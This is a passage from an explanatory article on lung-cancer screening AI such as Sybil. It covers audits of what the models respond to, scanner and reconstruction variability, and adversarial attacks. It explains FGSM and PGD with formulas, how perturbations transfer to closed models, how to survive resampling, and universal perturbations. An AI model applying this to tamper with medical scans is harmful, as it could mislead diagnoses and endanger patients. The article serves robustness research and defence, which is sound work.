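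A model may be right to assign risk to the background of a scan. Emphysema, for example, isn't a nodule but raises the risk of lung cancer. Radiology Business' *Beyond just nodules* covers a study in which adding features of the whole lung improved long-term predictions, even for people whose first scan was negative. Sobieski and colleagues found that Sybil's background term tended to rise with the patient's age, which the model never receives as an input. They suggest that it picks up age from signs such as bone density, although the evidence for the link with age is modest (p = 0.05 in one collection and 0.027 in the other). A background score is harder to defend when the scan contains a visible tumour that adds nothing to the predicted risk.

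Some independent evidence suggests that Sybil relies on what surrounds the lungs. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) removed the slices above and below the lungs before running Sybil. Its AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.837. Its sensitivity fell from 0.722 to 0.556, which means it found 20 of the 36 cancers in the test set instead of 26. The processing also limited the brightness range, so the missing slices may not explain the whole drop.

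Another way to study what a model responds to is to look at its attention maps, which show where in a scan it gives most weight. Hall (2025) reports in *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* that, in a Korean study of 18,057 people, Sybil's maps often failed to locate the tumour. The problem was worst for cancers that weren't yet visible.

Sobieski and colleagues instead replaced the regions favoured by the attention branch with the tissue or empty space that the bridge estimated to be most likely, then measured the effect on the score. Some of these regions were outside the lungs. In one patient without cancer, two ECG electrodes on the chest accounted for half of the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that Sybil learned to associate electrodes with seriously ill patients. In other scans, the score depended on what looked like the metal snaps of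 a hospital gown, on a metal object behind the patient's back or on an enlarged thyroid. A cross-section of one patient's chin lowered the score, perhaps because it resembled a large benign nodule. These are individual cases, and the researchers don't report how common they are.

### The same nodule in different places

Sybil's response to a nodule can depend on the nodule's location. In one patient, Sobieski and colleagues inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 points. Sybil responded strongly to it at the base of the lung, more weakly near the pleura (the membrane that surrounds the lungs), and not at all at one of the points.

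They then put 20 nodules, ten malignant and ten benign, into the scans of 12 patients, with about 900 insertions for each combination. Nodules in the upper lobes raised the score more than the same nodules in the middle or lower lobes. Established risk calculators also treat an upper-lobe position as a sign of malignancy. The pattern didn't differ noticeably between patients, and placing the nodule in the left or right lung made no difference.

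The weaker response near the pleura is more worrying, because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually starts in the outer part of the lung. Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation in the nodules' effects, but letting the trend differ between nodules raised this to 46%. Only the malignant nodules had less effect on the model closer to the pleura.

Sobieski and colleagues think zero-padding may be the cause, but they didn't test this. A convolutional network surrounds its input with zeros so that it can process the borders, and this can weaken its response there. The chest wall lies between the pleura and the border of the image, so the effect would have to reach some distance inwards.

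### What the audit implies for tampering

Erasing a tumour well enough to fool a radiologist may not fool Sybil, although CT-GAN succeeded against an older model. The effect depends on the patient. If the tumour drives the score, removing it should lower the score. If the risk comes from the background, the score may stay high after the tumour is gone. That score would still be right about the patient, though for reasons that have little to do with the tumour, and a radiologist who sees it alongside a clean scan might look again.

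The effect of an injected nodule on Sybil's score would depend on the nodule and its location. A malignant-looking nodule near the pleura could alarm a radiologist but barely change the score. A radiologist would disregard the electrodes, but they raise the score, so someone could in principle change it without altering the lungs in the scan. Nobody has tested this as an attack.

A small change in score can matter. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, the median one-year score was 3.1% for the hospital patients with lung cancer and 1.1% for those without. That gap is about 1.1 on the logit scale, a little over half the effect of nodule A in the invented example.

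These results don't give a success rate for an attack. Sobieski and colleagues set a threshold that would catch at least 95% of cancers, but they used it to interpret the risk scores and didn't report how many patients an edit moved across it. They also inserted nodules throughout the lung to map Sybil's response, whereas an attacker would need only one position that worked. LUNA25 is part of the NLST, the trial that supplied Sybil's training data, so the smaller collection better shows how Sybil responds to unfamiliar patients. Other risk models may have different weaknesses. The audit needs only a model's input scans and output scores, so a hospital or regulator could repeat it on a closed commercial product.

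### How much do results change without tampering?

Hospitals change radiation doses, reconstruction kernels and scanners for ordinary reasons, and these changes can also alter a model's output. If one of these changes, such as a new kernel, can shift a result by a certain amount, a shift of that size isn't evidence that anyone has altered the file.

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, tested an open nodule detector trained on LUNA16. He compared 155 nodules in NLST scans reconstructed from the same raw data, once with a soft kernel and once with a sharp one. The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, and eight nodules (5.2%) crossed 6 mm or 8 mm, the sizes at which the recommended follow-up changes. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold, and none of those above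 10 mm did. Some nodules came out larger and others smaller. The detector's confidence score for the nodules didn't change significantly.

When Soliman simulated the added noise of a lower dose, the detector became less confident, especially about nodules under 6 mm, but it rarely missed a nodule completely and its measurements stayed about the same. The sizes of the simulated effects are unreliable, since a simulated change of reconstruction kernel shifted the measured diameter by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change did.

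Going from a soft to a sharp kernel shifted the detector's internal representation of a nodule in almost the same direction for scanners from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba. The DICOM header may not show such a change. In scans of a test object, images from two reconstruction methods carried the same kernel label, "STANDARD", although they could be distinguished by a simple analysis of the pixels.

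Thick slices may reduce detection more than noise does. In Soliman's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a pilot with 21 scans, the same detector found 45.2% of nodules in the original images, 41% to 42% after he simulated a half or a quarter of the dose, and 26.2% after he simulated 5 mm slices. The low starting figure is a reason for caution, because the detector found 78.2% of nodules in the 154 scans studied in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026). The German rules also require slices much thinner than 5 mm. Mao and colleagues found no significant difference between 1 mm and 2 mm slices for the commercial AVIEW software.

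The sharp kernel also led AVIEW, in one example, to label a solid nodule as calcified. Calcified nodules are excluded when choosing the nodule that guides follow-up, so the software can find a nodule and still leave it out of the decision. In a failure unrelated to image quality, AVIEW left a lesion of 39,810 mm³ (about 42 mm across if spherical) unmarked in every reconstruction because it treats anything above 30,000 mm³ as a mass, not a nodule.

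*Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* found stable AUCs for Sybil in large samples. In 1,961 pairs of scans with a standard and a lung filter, the one-year AUC was 0.98 for both filters. In 1,049 pairs with a standard and a bone filter, the AUC was 0.84 for the standard filter (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99) and 0.86 for the bone filter. The study also found no significant difference between Siemens and Toshiba scanners.

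Individual scores are less steady. In *Exploring the Impact of Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters*, Zhuang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) reconstructed each of 169 low-dose scans with six combinations of kernel and slice thickness, and found that Sybil's risk scores varied with both. The two studies are compatible, because a kernel that doubled every patient's risk score would leave the AUC unchanged but put more patients above a fixed threshold.

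Newer models may also be sensitive to how a scan is reconstructed. In *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT*, Aberle, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested a foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, on 59 screening scans with the same six combinations. Its features stayed close to those from the reference reconstruction, with an average concordance between 0.937 and 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The accuracy of nodule classification based on those features still varied between reconstructions, but only seven of the 56 labelled nodules were cancers, so some of that variation could be chance.

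## How can changes too small to see alter a model's answer?

An attacker uses the model itself to design an adversarial perturbation, whereas a new reconstruction kernel alters a scan in the same way whichever model analyses it. The attacker calculates how the model's output depends on each voxel, then changes the voxels slightly in the directions that increase its error. Each change can be smaller than the noise already in the scan, but together they can turn a correct answer into a wrong one because they all push the output the same way. Researchers demonstrated this on small models that classify lung nodules, mostly between 2020 and 2023. Nobody appears to have published such a test on Sybil or another whole-scan model.

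### Following the gradient

Developers train a neural network by calculating a gradient, which lists how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed, calculate the gradient for the scan's voxels instead, and adjust the voxels to increase the error.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

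x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the original scan, x′ the attacked scan, f the model, y the correct answer, L the measure of error and ε (epsilon) the limit on how much each voxel can change. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the voxels, which has one number for each voxel. The sign function turns a positive number into +1 and a negative number into −1, so the method raises or lowers each voxel by exactly epsilon. The size of each number doesn't matter because the limit applies to each voxel separately, so changing a voxel that has little influence doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

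The gradient is a reliable guide only near the original scan. After a full step of size epsilon, the best direction for some voxels may have reversed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the scan after t steps and α is the step size. If a voxel has moved more than epsilon from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed value. The projection also keeps every intensity between 0 and 1. The basic iterative method (BIM) is almost the same as PGD, but it starts from the original image, while PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit.

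All three are white-box attacks, because calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who doesn't have the model can calculate the gradient on a substitute model and hope that the perturbation also works on the target.

### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's intensity by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a logit. In an invented example, such a classifier takes in a cube of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels (262,144), and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.003. It gives one patient's nodule an 86% probability of cancer, a logit of about 1.82.

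An attacker with an epsilon of 0.004 lowers every voxel that has a positive weight and raises every voxel that has a negative one. The logit falls by

0.004 × 262,144 × 0.003 ≈ 3.15

which takes it to about −1.33 and the probability to 21%. On a brightness range of 1,400 HU, no voxel has changed by more than 5.6 HU. To push the probability up instead, the attacker reverses every sign.

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift would be 0.004 × 0.003 × √262,144, or about 0.006. The aligned perturbation produces a shift 512 times as large, although each voxel changes by the same amount.

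Noise in low-dose chest CT typically has a standard deviation of tens of HU, several times the size of the perturbation. The table compares the two, taking 30 HU as the noise level:

| Change to the cube | Size per voxel | Shift in the logit | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 86% |
| Aligned perturbation | 5.6 HU | −3.15 | 21% |
| Same size, random signs | 5.6 HU | about ±0.006 | 86% |
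| Independent noise | 30 HU | about ±0.03 | 86% |
| One average voxel, moved across the full range | 1,400 HU | ±0.003 | 86% |

The noise is more than five times as large as the aligned perturbation but changes the logit only about a hundredth as much. Real CT noise cancels out less completely, because reconstruction spreads it over neighbouring voxels, but it still has no systematic relation to the model's weights. The nodule detector in *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* found nodules in a test object about equally well at different noise levels, but the experiment didn't include noise computed to mislead it.

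A deep network isn't linear, but for a small enough change, its output is approximately a weighted sum, with the gradient supplying the weights. The example also shows that patients near 50% are the easiest to misclassify. Bringing the patient at 86% down to 50% takes an epsilon of 0.0023, or 3.2 HU, while a patient who starts at 52% needs only about 0.0001, or 0.14 HU.

### Attacks on nodule classifiers

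The most detailed results for lung CT come from Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. They trained VGG16, a general-purpose image network from 2014, to classify 2,600 nodules from LIDC-IDRI as cancer or not cancer. The labels came from pathology reports where these existed and otherwise from the radiologists' consensus. The researchers trained similar networks on mammograms and brain MRI. Their preprint, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), gives these accuracies:

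| Attack | Epsilon | Lung CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| PGD | 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| FGSM | 0.004 | 31.1% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

An epsilon of 0.004 is about one grey level in an ordinary image with 256 levels. Joel and colleagues don't give the brightness range they used for the CT images, so readers can't convert their epsilon to HU. The scale is also slightly unclear, because their methods section describes scaling the pixels to unit variance, while their appendix gives a range from 0 to 1.

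PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every epsilon tested, and the difference was largest for MRI. On CT, FGSM was slightly less effective at 0.006 than at 0.004, leaving an accuracy of 31.6%, which is consistent with the idea that one large step can overshoot.

Each model's lowest accuracy is suspiciously close to 100% minus its original accuracy. PGD cut the MRI model's accuracy from 93.64% to 6.36%, and the mammography model's fell from 76.43% to as low as 23.57%, both exact matches. The CT model's low of 25.64% is about one percentage point above the corresponding figure. This would happen if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, which would become correct. The software probably pushed each image away from the model's own answer rather than from the true diagnosis.

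A follow-up by Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, supports this reading. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, the models' accuracy was 50.6% for CT, 50.2% for mammography and 50.0% for MRI. If the attack reversed every answer a model gave, its accuracy would be exactly 50%.

The 25.6% for lung CT therefore understates the damage. An attacker who knew the diagnosis would reverse only the model's correct answers, which could bring the accuracy close to zero.

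*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a review that concentrates on work from 2023 to 2025, still cites an accuracy of 25.6% for CT at an epsilon of 0.004. The 2023 follow-up repeats that CT figure, but it gives 7.65% for MRI, while the review's 6.4% matches only the earlier study. The CT figure therefore comes from a 2021 experiment on a network design that was already seven years old, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of current models.

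Joel and colleagues found that an epsilon below 0.0003 was enough to change the model's answer for the most vulnerable fifth of the CT images. Leaving these images out raised the model's accuracy on unaltered images from 75.4% to 81.3%, so its accuracy on the vulnerable fifth must have been about 52%, barely better than chance. The model had little basis for a decision on most of these images, and the researchers suggest passing them to a radiologist. This would not stop a stronger attack, because at an epsilon of 0.004 PGD also reversed the model's confident answers.

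Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, ran a similar test on nodules from the NLST, so their data are closer to screening. Three networks that predicted malignancy had accuracies of 75.1%, 75.5% and 76% on the original images. After an FGSM attack, these fell to 46.4%, 39.2% and 39.7%. The researchers also tried changing a single pixel, using a search to choose the pixel and its new value. As in the linear example, this one large change had far less effect than many small ones, lowering each network's accuracy by only about three percentage points, to 72.2%, 73% and 73%.

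Both groups then retrained their models on attacked images and recovered much of the lost accuracy. Their results agree, but both groups used small classifiers that were right only about three-quarters of the time before any attack. A screening programme would be unlikely to rely on such a model, and its errors under attack don't show how a better one would respond.

Li and Liu (2023) report a more dramatic result for chest CT, though not for cancer. In *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, they used FGSM to reduce a model's accuracy on images without COVID-19 from 80% to 0%. They tested only about 40 such images, a tenth of the 397 they had. Their example images have epsilons from 0.1 to 0.3, 25 to 75 times the 0.004 in the nodule study, and they say a person could see the change at 0.3. The attack also went in only one direction, and a model that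 answered "COVID-19" for every image would score 0% on the same test.

### What about three-dimensional models?

Joel and colleagues gave their network two-dimensional images of nodules, but screening software works with volumes, for which there is much less evidence. In *On the Robustness of Deep Learning based Lung Nodule Classification*, Shen, Tsai and colleagues (2020) studied how noise affects a network that classifies three-dimensional nodule images as benign or malignant. *Improving robustness of a deep learning-based lung-nodule classification model of CT images* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to make a nodule classifier less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations against a three-dimensional nodule detector in order to retrain it.

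No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied FGSM or PGD to a whole-scan risk model. Such a test would be straightforward for Sybil because its parameters are public.

There are reasons to expect either result. A volume contains far more voxels than a slice has pixels, so an attacker has more small changes to add up. In the linear example, the advantage of aligned over random changes grows with the square root of the number of pixels or voxels, from 224 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels to 512 for the cube. But a model trained on many thousands of scans may depend less on accidental patterns than one trained on fewer than 2,000 nodules.

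What an attacker has to change also depends on the model's task. To change a classifier's answer, an attacker has to push one probability across a threshold. With a nodule detector, a perturbation that suppresses one candidate might create others elsewhere in the lungs. With a risk model, the attacker may not need to push the score past 50%. The perturbation in the linear example moves the logit almost three times as far as the gap between the median Sybil scores of hospital patients with and without cancer. Whether a perturbation of the same size would move Sybil's output that far is unknown.

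### Are medical models more fragile than others?

Joel and colleagues ran the same attacks on two standard collections of non-medical images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). With PGD at an epsilon of 0.004, accuracy stayed at 99.0% on the digits and fell from 86.1% to 71.9% on the photographs. Fooling the models on most images required an epsilon above 0.07 for the digits and above 0.01 for the photographs. They concluded that medical models are more vulnerable.

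Ma and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2021). According to a summary in Computer Vision News (2020), they proposed two causes. The first is that developers use networks designed for natural images, and these networks have many more parameters than a simpler medical task requires. They found that the patterns inside such networks were rather simple for medical images and much more complex for natural ones. The second cause is a sharp loss landscape, meaning that the error rises steeply when the image changes slightly.

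The second cause, that the error rises steeply, explains less than it seems to. FGSM and PGD work by finding the direction in which the error rises fastest, so a steep rise is almost the same thing as vulnerability to these attacks. This doesn't explain why the error would rise more steeply for medical images.

Researchers can test the first cause by varying the size of a network while keeping the task the same. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* did this with chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. After adversarial training, the smallest network was the most robust for the X-rays and skin lesions, but a much larger one was the most robust for the retinal scans. Excess size may therefore contribute to fragility in some tasks, but it isn't a general explanation. The comparison doesn't include CT, and adversarial training may favour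 a different network size than ordinary training does.

Another possible cause is that medical images closely resemble one another. Joel and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation can then push an image's internal representation well outside the usual range. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* also cites Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks tend to act on areas outside the diseased region. For lung CT, this fits the Sybil audit, in which ECG electrodes and other objects outside the lungs affected the score. If a model relies on such areas, an attacker has more voxels to manipulate.

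A more basic problem with the comparison to digits and photographs is image size. The CT and MRI images were 224 pixels wide and the non-medical ones only 32, so the medical images had 49 times as many pixels. If ordinary noise moves two linear models' outputs by the same amount, an aligned perturbation moves the output of the model with more pixels further, in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, which here gives a factor of seven. An epsilon of 0.01 on the photographs would therefore correspond to about 0.0014 on the MRI images, and PGD began to fool the MRI model on most images between 0.001 and 0.002. Image size alone could therefore explain the whole difference between brain MRI and the photographs.

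It doesn't account for the mammograms, which were 116 pixels wide. The same rule predicts that most answers would be wrong at an epsilon of about 0.003, but most were already wrong at 0.001. The mammography and CT models were also much less accurate before any attack, so more of their images probably lay close to the decision threshold. They were trained on a few thousand lesions at most, compared with collections of 60,000 photographs and 70,000 digits. A network trained on fewer examples more easily picks up accidental patterns, which an attacker can exploit.

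The number of classes, by contrast, should have made the non-medical models easier to fool, since each image had nine possible wrong answers instead of one. A fair test would match the image size, number of training images, number of classes and original accuracy, and this comparison matched none of them. The results show that these particular medical models were fragile, but don't establish that the use of medical images was the reason.

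### Would the perturbation reach the model intact?

Joel and colleagues attacked images that they had already cropped, resized and scaled for the network. Someone tampering with a scan in the PACS would have to change the stored file before the screening software processes it. How much of the perturbation survives depends on that processing.

CT files normally store brightness as whole numbers, usually in steps of one HU. In the linear example, the attacker could round 5.6 HU down to 5 and stay within the limit. The probability of cancer would then fall to about 27% instead of 21%, so rounding would hardly weaken the attack. Rounding matters more for very small perturbations. On a range of 1,400 HU, the epsilon of 0.0003 that changed the answer for the most vulnerable CT images is only 0.42 HU. If the original values are whole numbers, rounding to the nearest HU removes such a change completely.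 But the attacker could instead change fewer voxels by a full HU each, which in a linear model can shift the output at least as far, so rounding doesn't protect even these images.

In windowing, software maps a selected range of brightness onto the model's scale. It sets everything below the range to the minimum and everything above it to the maximum, so changes to those voxels disappear. With a range from −1000 to 400 HU, a perturbation would lose its effect in dense bone but keep it in the lungs and in most nodules. A wider range also shrinks the changes that remain, so 5.6 HU becomes 0.004 of a 1,400 HU range but 0.0028 of a 2,000 HU range. The same altered file could therefore succeed against one product and fail against another that uses a wider range.

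Resampling can weaken the perturbation more. Software often converts scans to a standard voxel size by averaging or interpolating between neighbouring voxels. If it averages blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels, and the attacker has raised and lowered the voxels in each block independently, a perturbation of 5.6 HU shrinks to about 2 HU on average. If the attacker has moved all eight voxels in the same direction, the perturbation keeps its full size.

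An attacker who knows how the software resamples scans can account for the averaging. If R is the resampling step, they calculate the gradient of the error for f(R(x)) instead of f(x), which favours patterns that survive it. The same approach works for windowing within the selected range. Sybil's code is public, so an attacker can reproduce its processing exactly. For a closed product such as AVIEW, they would have to guess both the processing and the model, and a wrong guess about the voxel size could weaken the perturbation considerably.

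## Why does an attack built without the target model still work on it?

An attacker who targets a closed product has to build the attack without access to its model. This hardly matters for a generated edit, because it changes the evidence that every competent reader relies on. An adversarial perturbation works on the target only to the extent that the target shares the weaknesses of the model used to compute it. In tests on chest X-rays and other medical images, transfer ranged from almost none to nearly complete, depending on how similar the two models were, but direct evidence for lung CT is lacking.

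### False evidence and shared weaknesses

Mirsky and colleagues trained CT-GAN without the cancer-detection model it later deceived. Erasing a 12 mm tumour from a scan with voxels 0.7 mm wide changes about 2,600 voxels by roughly 800 HU each, so accurate models should all find healthy lung there, even if their architectures and training data differ. The main exception is a model that wasn't relying on the tumour, which was sometimes true of Sybil.

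A perturbation of 5.6 HU leaves the tumour clearly visible, so an attack built on a substitute model works on the target only if both models make much the same mistake.

### How much of a perturbation carries over

The linear classifier from the previous section makes this precise. It has 262,144 voxels and gives a patient's nodule an 86% probability of cancer. Suppose now that the attacker can't see its weights wᵢ and computes the perturbation on a substitute with weights vᵢ. The attacker moves each voxel by epsilon against the sign of vᵢ, which changes the target's logit by

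−ε · Σ wᵢ · sign(vᵢ)

A voxel lowers the target's logit if the two weights have the same sign and raises it if they don't. If the target's weights are all 0.003 in size and the signs agree in a fraction p of the voxels, the attacker gets 2p − 1 of the shift that the target's own weights would have given. At 60% agreement, 60% of the voxels push the logit down and 40% push it back up, leaving a fifth. With an epsilon of 0.004, the results are:

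| Voxels whose signs agree | Share of the shift that carries over | Target's probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 21% |
| 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 60% | 20% | 77% |
| 50% | 0% | 86% |
| 40% | −20% | 92% |

At 50%, the perturbation is no better than random signs. Below 50%, it backfires.

Real weights differ in size, so agreement matters most where the target's weights are large. Suppose a tenth of the voxels carry half of the target's total weight. If the two models agree on all of those voxels and only by chance on the rest, their signs match in 55% of voxels, but half of the shift carries over, compared with a tenth if all the weights were equal in size.

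An attacker can also combine several substitutes. If every model's signs are a noisy copy of one common pattern, and any two models agree in 60% of voxels, taking the majority sign from three substitutes cancels some of their noise and raises the share that carries over from 20% to 28%. With unlimited substitutes, the share would level off at about 45%, because the target's signs also contain noise that no substitute shares.

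The attacker's other option is to use a larger epsilon. At 60% agreement, lowering the probability to 21% takes five times as much, or 28 HU per voxel instead of 5.6. That is close to the scan's assumed noise of 30 HU. If the perturbation is unrelated to the noise, the two combine to about 41 HU, as if the scanner had used roughly half the radiation dose. At 55% agreement the attacker would need 56 HU, and the scan would look more than twice as noisy. A radiologist might blame the scanner for the extra noise at 28 HU, but would be less likely to overlook it at 56 HU.

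### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that separately trained models share weaknesses because fragile patterns in the data help to predict the answer, so any model trained on similar data tends to learn them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number h(x) computed from an image. Let y be +1 for cancer and −1 for no cancer, and shift h so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y · h(x) is positive, so it tends to point to the right answer. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the allowed limits, to lower it as much as possible. A useful feature whose average falls below zero under attack is fragile (the paper's term is "non-robust").

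Suppose the tissue around cancers were on average 2 HU denser than the tissue around benign nodules. No radiologist would see the difference, but a model could learn it from enough scans, and an attacker allowed to change each voxel by up to 5.6 HU could reverse it. The same attack would barely change the nodule's diameter. Ordinary training encourages a model to use both the density difference and the diameter.

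To show that fragile features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10 until a standard network mistook each one for another class, then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class. A picture of a dog might carry an invisible perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat", so the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

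In a harder version, they relabelled each class as a fixed wrong class, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. This result also addresses an objection from Gabriel Goh, who showed that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set. In the fixed version, any such leak would lower the score.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result matches the account's prediction. As a counterexample, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are therefore not the only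 source of adversarial vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a more serious challenge. The researchers took fragile features from networks trained on labelled images and gave them to networks that learn without labels, such as by filling in masked parts of a picture or removing noise. Under the least favourable of four training methods, the fragile features in CIFAR-10 kept only 31% of the usefulness of the full images, compared with 79% for the robust features. Perturbations transferred well between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

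*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real properties of the world that people can't perceive, or artefacts. In CT, some could well be artefacts. If a trial happened to scan more of its cancer patients with a sharp kernel, the texture that kernel produces would predict cancer only in that trial's data, and every model trained on that data could learn it. Whether a feature is real makes no difference to an attacker, as long as both models use it. Both accounts therefore predict good transfer between models trained in the same way on the same scans, but they differ on what happens when the training method changes. All of these experiments used photographs, not medical images.

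### What makes two medical models alike

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues measured how much each kind of similarity between the substitute and the target affects an attack's success in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020). They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, and trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They split the development images for each task into two halves by patient, so that a substitute could learn from the same half as the target or from the other. They computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the substitute and applied them to the target. Their epsilon was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

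The table gives the target's average AUC for networks that started from random weights. A value below 0.5 means the attacked model ranked patients worse than chance.

| Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
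| Other architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

When the attacker's model and the target shared neither architecture nor images, the attack still caused between 28% and 48% of the damage it did when they shared both. These figures probably overstate how well a real attack would work, because the two sets of images were halves of the same collection, and scans from two hospitals would differ more.

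Pretraining had the largest effect. Developers often start a medical network with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rather than random ones. For the retinal images, when target and substitute were both pretrained and had the same architecture, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, so the attacked model ranked practically every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. With different architectures, it still fell to 0.24. For chest X-rays with different architectures, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.50 if both networks were pretrained, and only from 0.75 to 0.64 if neither was.

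Pretraining made attacks transfer less well for the lymph-node images, where it also didn't improve accuracy. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep more of what they learned on ImageNet when it helps with the new task, and that the retained features bring the networks' decision boundaries closer together. A decision boundary separates the images that a model assigns to different classes. Their explanation fits the pattern, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

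The arrangement of the changes mattered, as it does in the linear example. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which kept their size but destroyed the pattern. With these shuffled perturbations, the AUC for chest X-rays stayed at 0.75 at the epsilon used in the table.

PGD lowered the chest X-ray AUC further as epsilon increased, to 0.65 at an epsilon of 0.005, 0.57 at 0.01 and 0.45 at 0.03 (epsilon is on a scale from 0 to 1). These figures are averages over substitutes with the same architecture as the target and substitutes with the other architecture. At 0.01, the researchers could already see a subtle change in the X-rays, while the retinal and tissue images still looked almost untouched. They judged this by eye and recommend a blinded test with medical experts. Because the perturbations became visible before they did most of their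 damage, the researchers conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the model. White-box results such as those of Joel and colleagues, whose classifiers failed at 0.004 or less, therefore overstate the danger to a closed product.

### One pattern for every patient

A perturbation made for one image can also work on another. In the linear classifier this happens automatically, because the gradient has the same signs for every scan, so the pattern that lowers one patient's logit by 3.15 lowers every patient's by 3.15. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, but a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can still fool the model on most images. To find one, the attacker goes through a set of images, adds a small correction for each image on which the current pattern doesn't yet fool the model, and keeps the total within a fixed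 size. The attacker can then add the finished pattern to new images without computing anything for the individual patient.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested this on seven architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The chest X-ray task was to tell pneumonia from normal lungs, with 1,800 training images and 540 test images. An Inception-v3 network classified 97.6% of the test images correctly. A universal perturbation with 4% of the average image's overall magnitude, or roughly 5 grey levels out of 255 for a typical pixel, changed its answer on 81.7% of them, compared with 2.4% for a random pattern of the same size. The researchers call the perturbation almost imperceptible.

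They could also choose which answer the network gave. With a pattern half that size, the same network called 96.1% of the X-rays normal, and with a different pattern it called 93.3% of them pneumonia. Half of the test images belonged to each class, so about 50% would have received the chosen answer without a pattern.

These patterns worked across patients but transferred poorly to other models. When the researchers applied the Inception-v3 pattern to the other six architectures, it changed the answer on only about 10% of chest X-rays on average, barely more than a random pattern does. The figure was about 2% for retinal scans and 45% for skin photographs. This is surprising because Bortsova and colleagues used smaller perturbations that still transferred between pretrained networks. One possible explanation is that a pattern computed for one image can exploit any weakness in how models classify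 that image, including weaknesses that several models share. A universal pattern has to exploit weaknesses that affect nearly every image, and these may be more specific to one network. Hirano and colleagues instead suggest that the small number of classes and the lack of colour in most of their images explain the poor transfer. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

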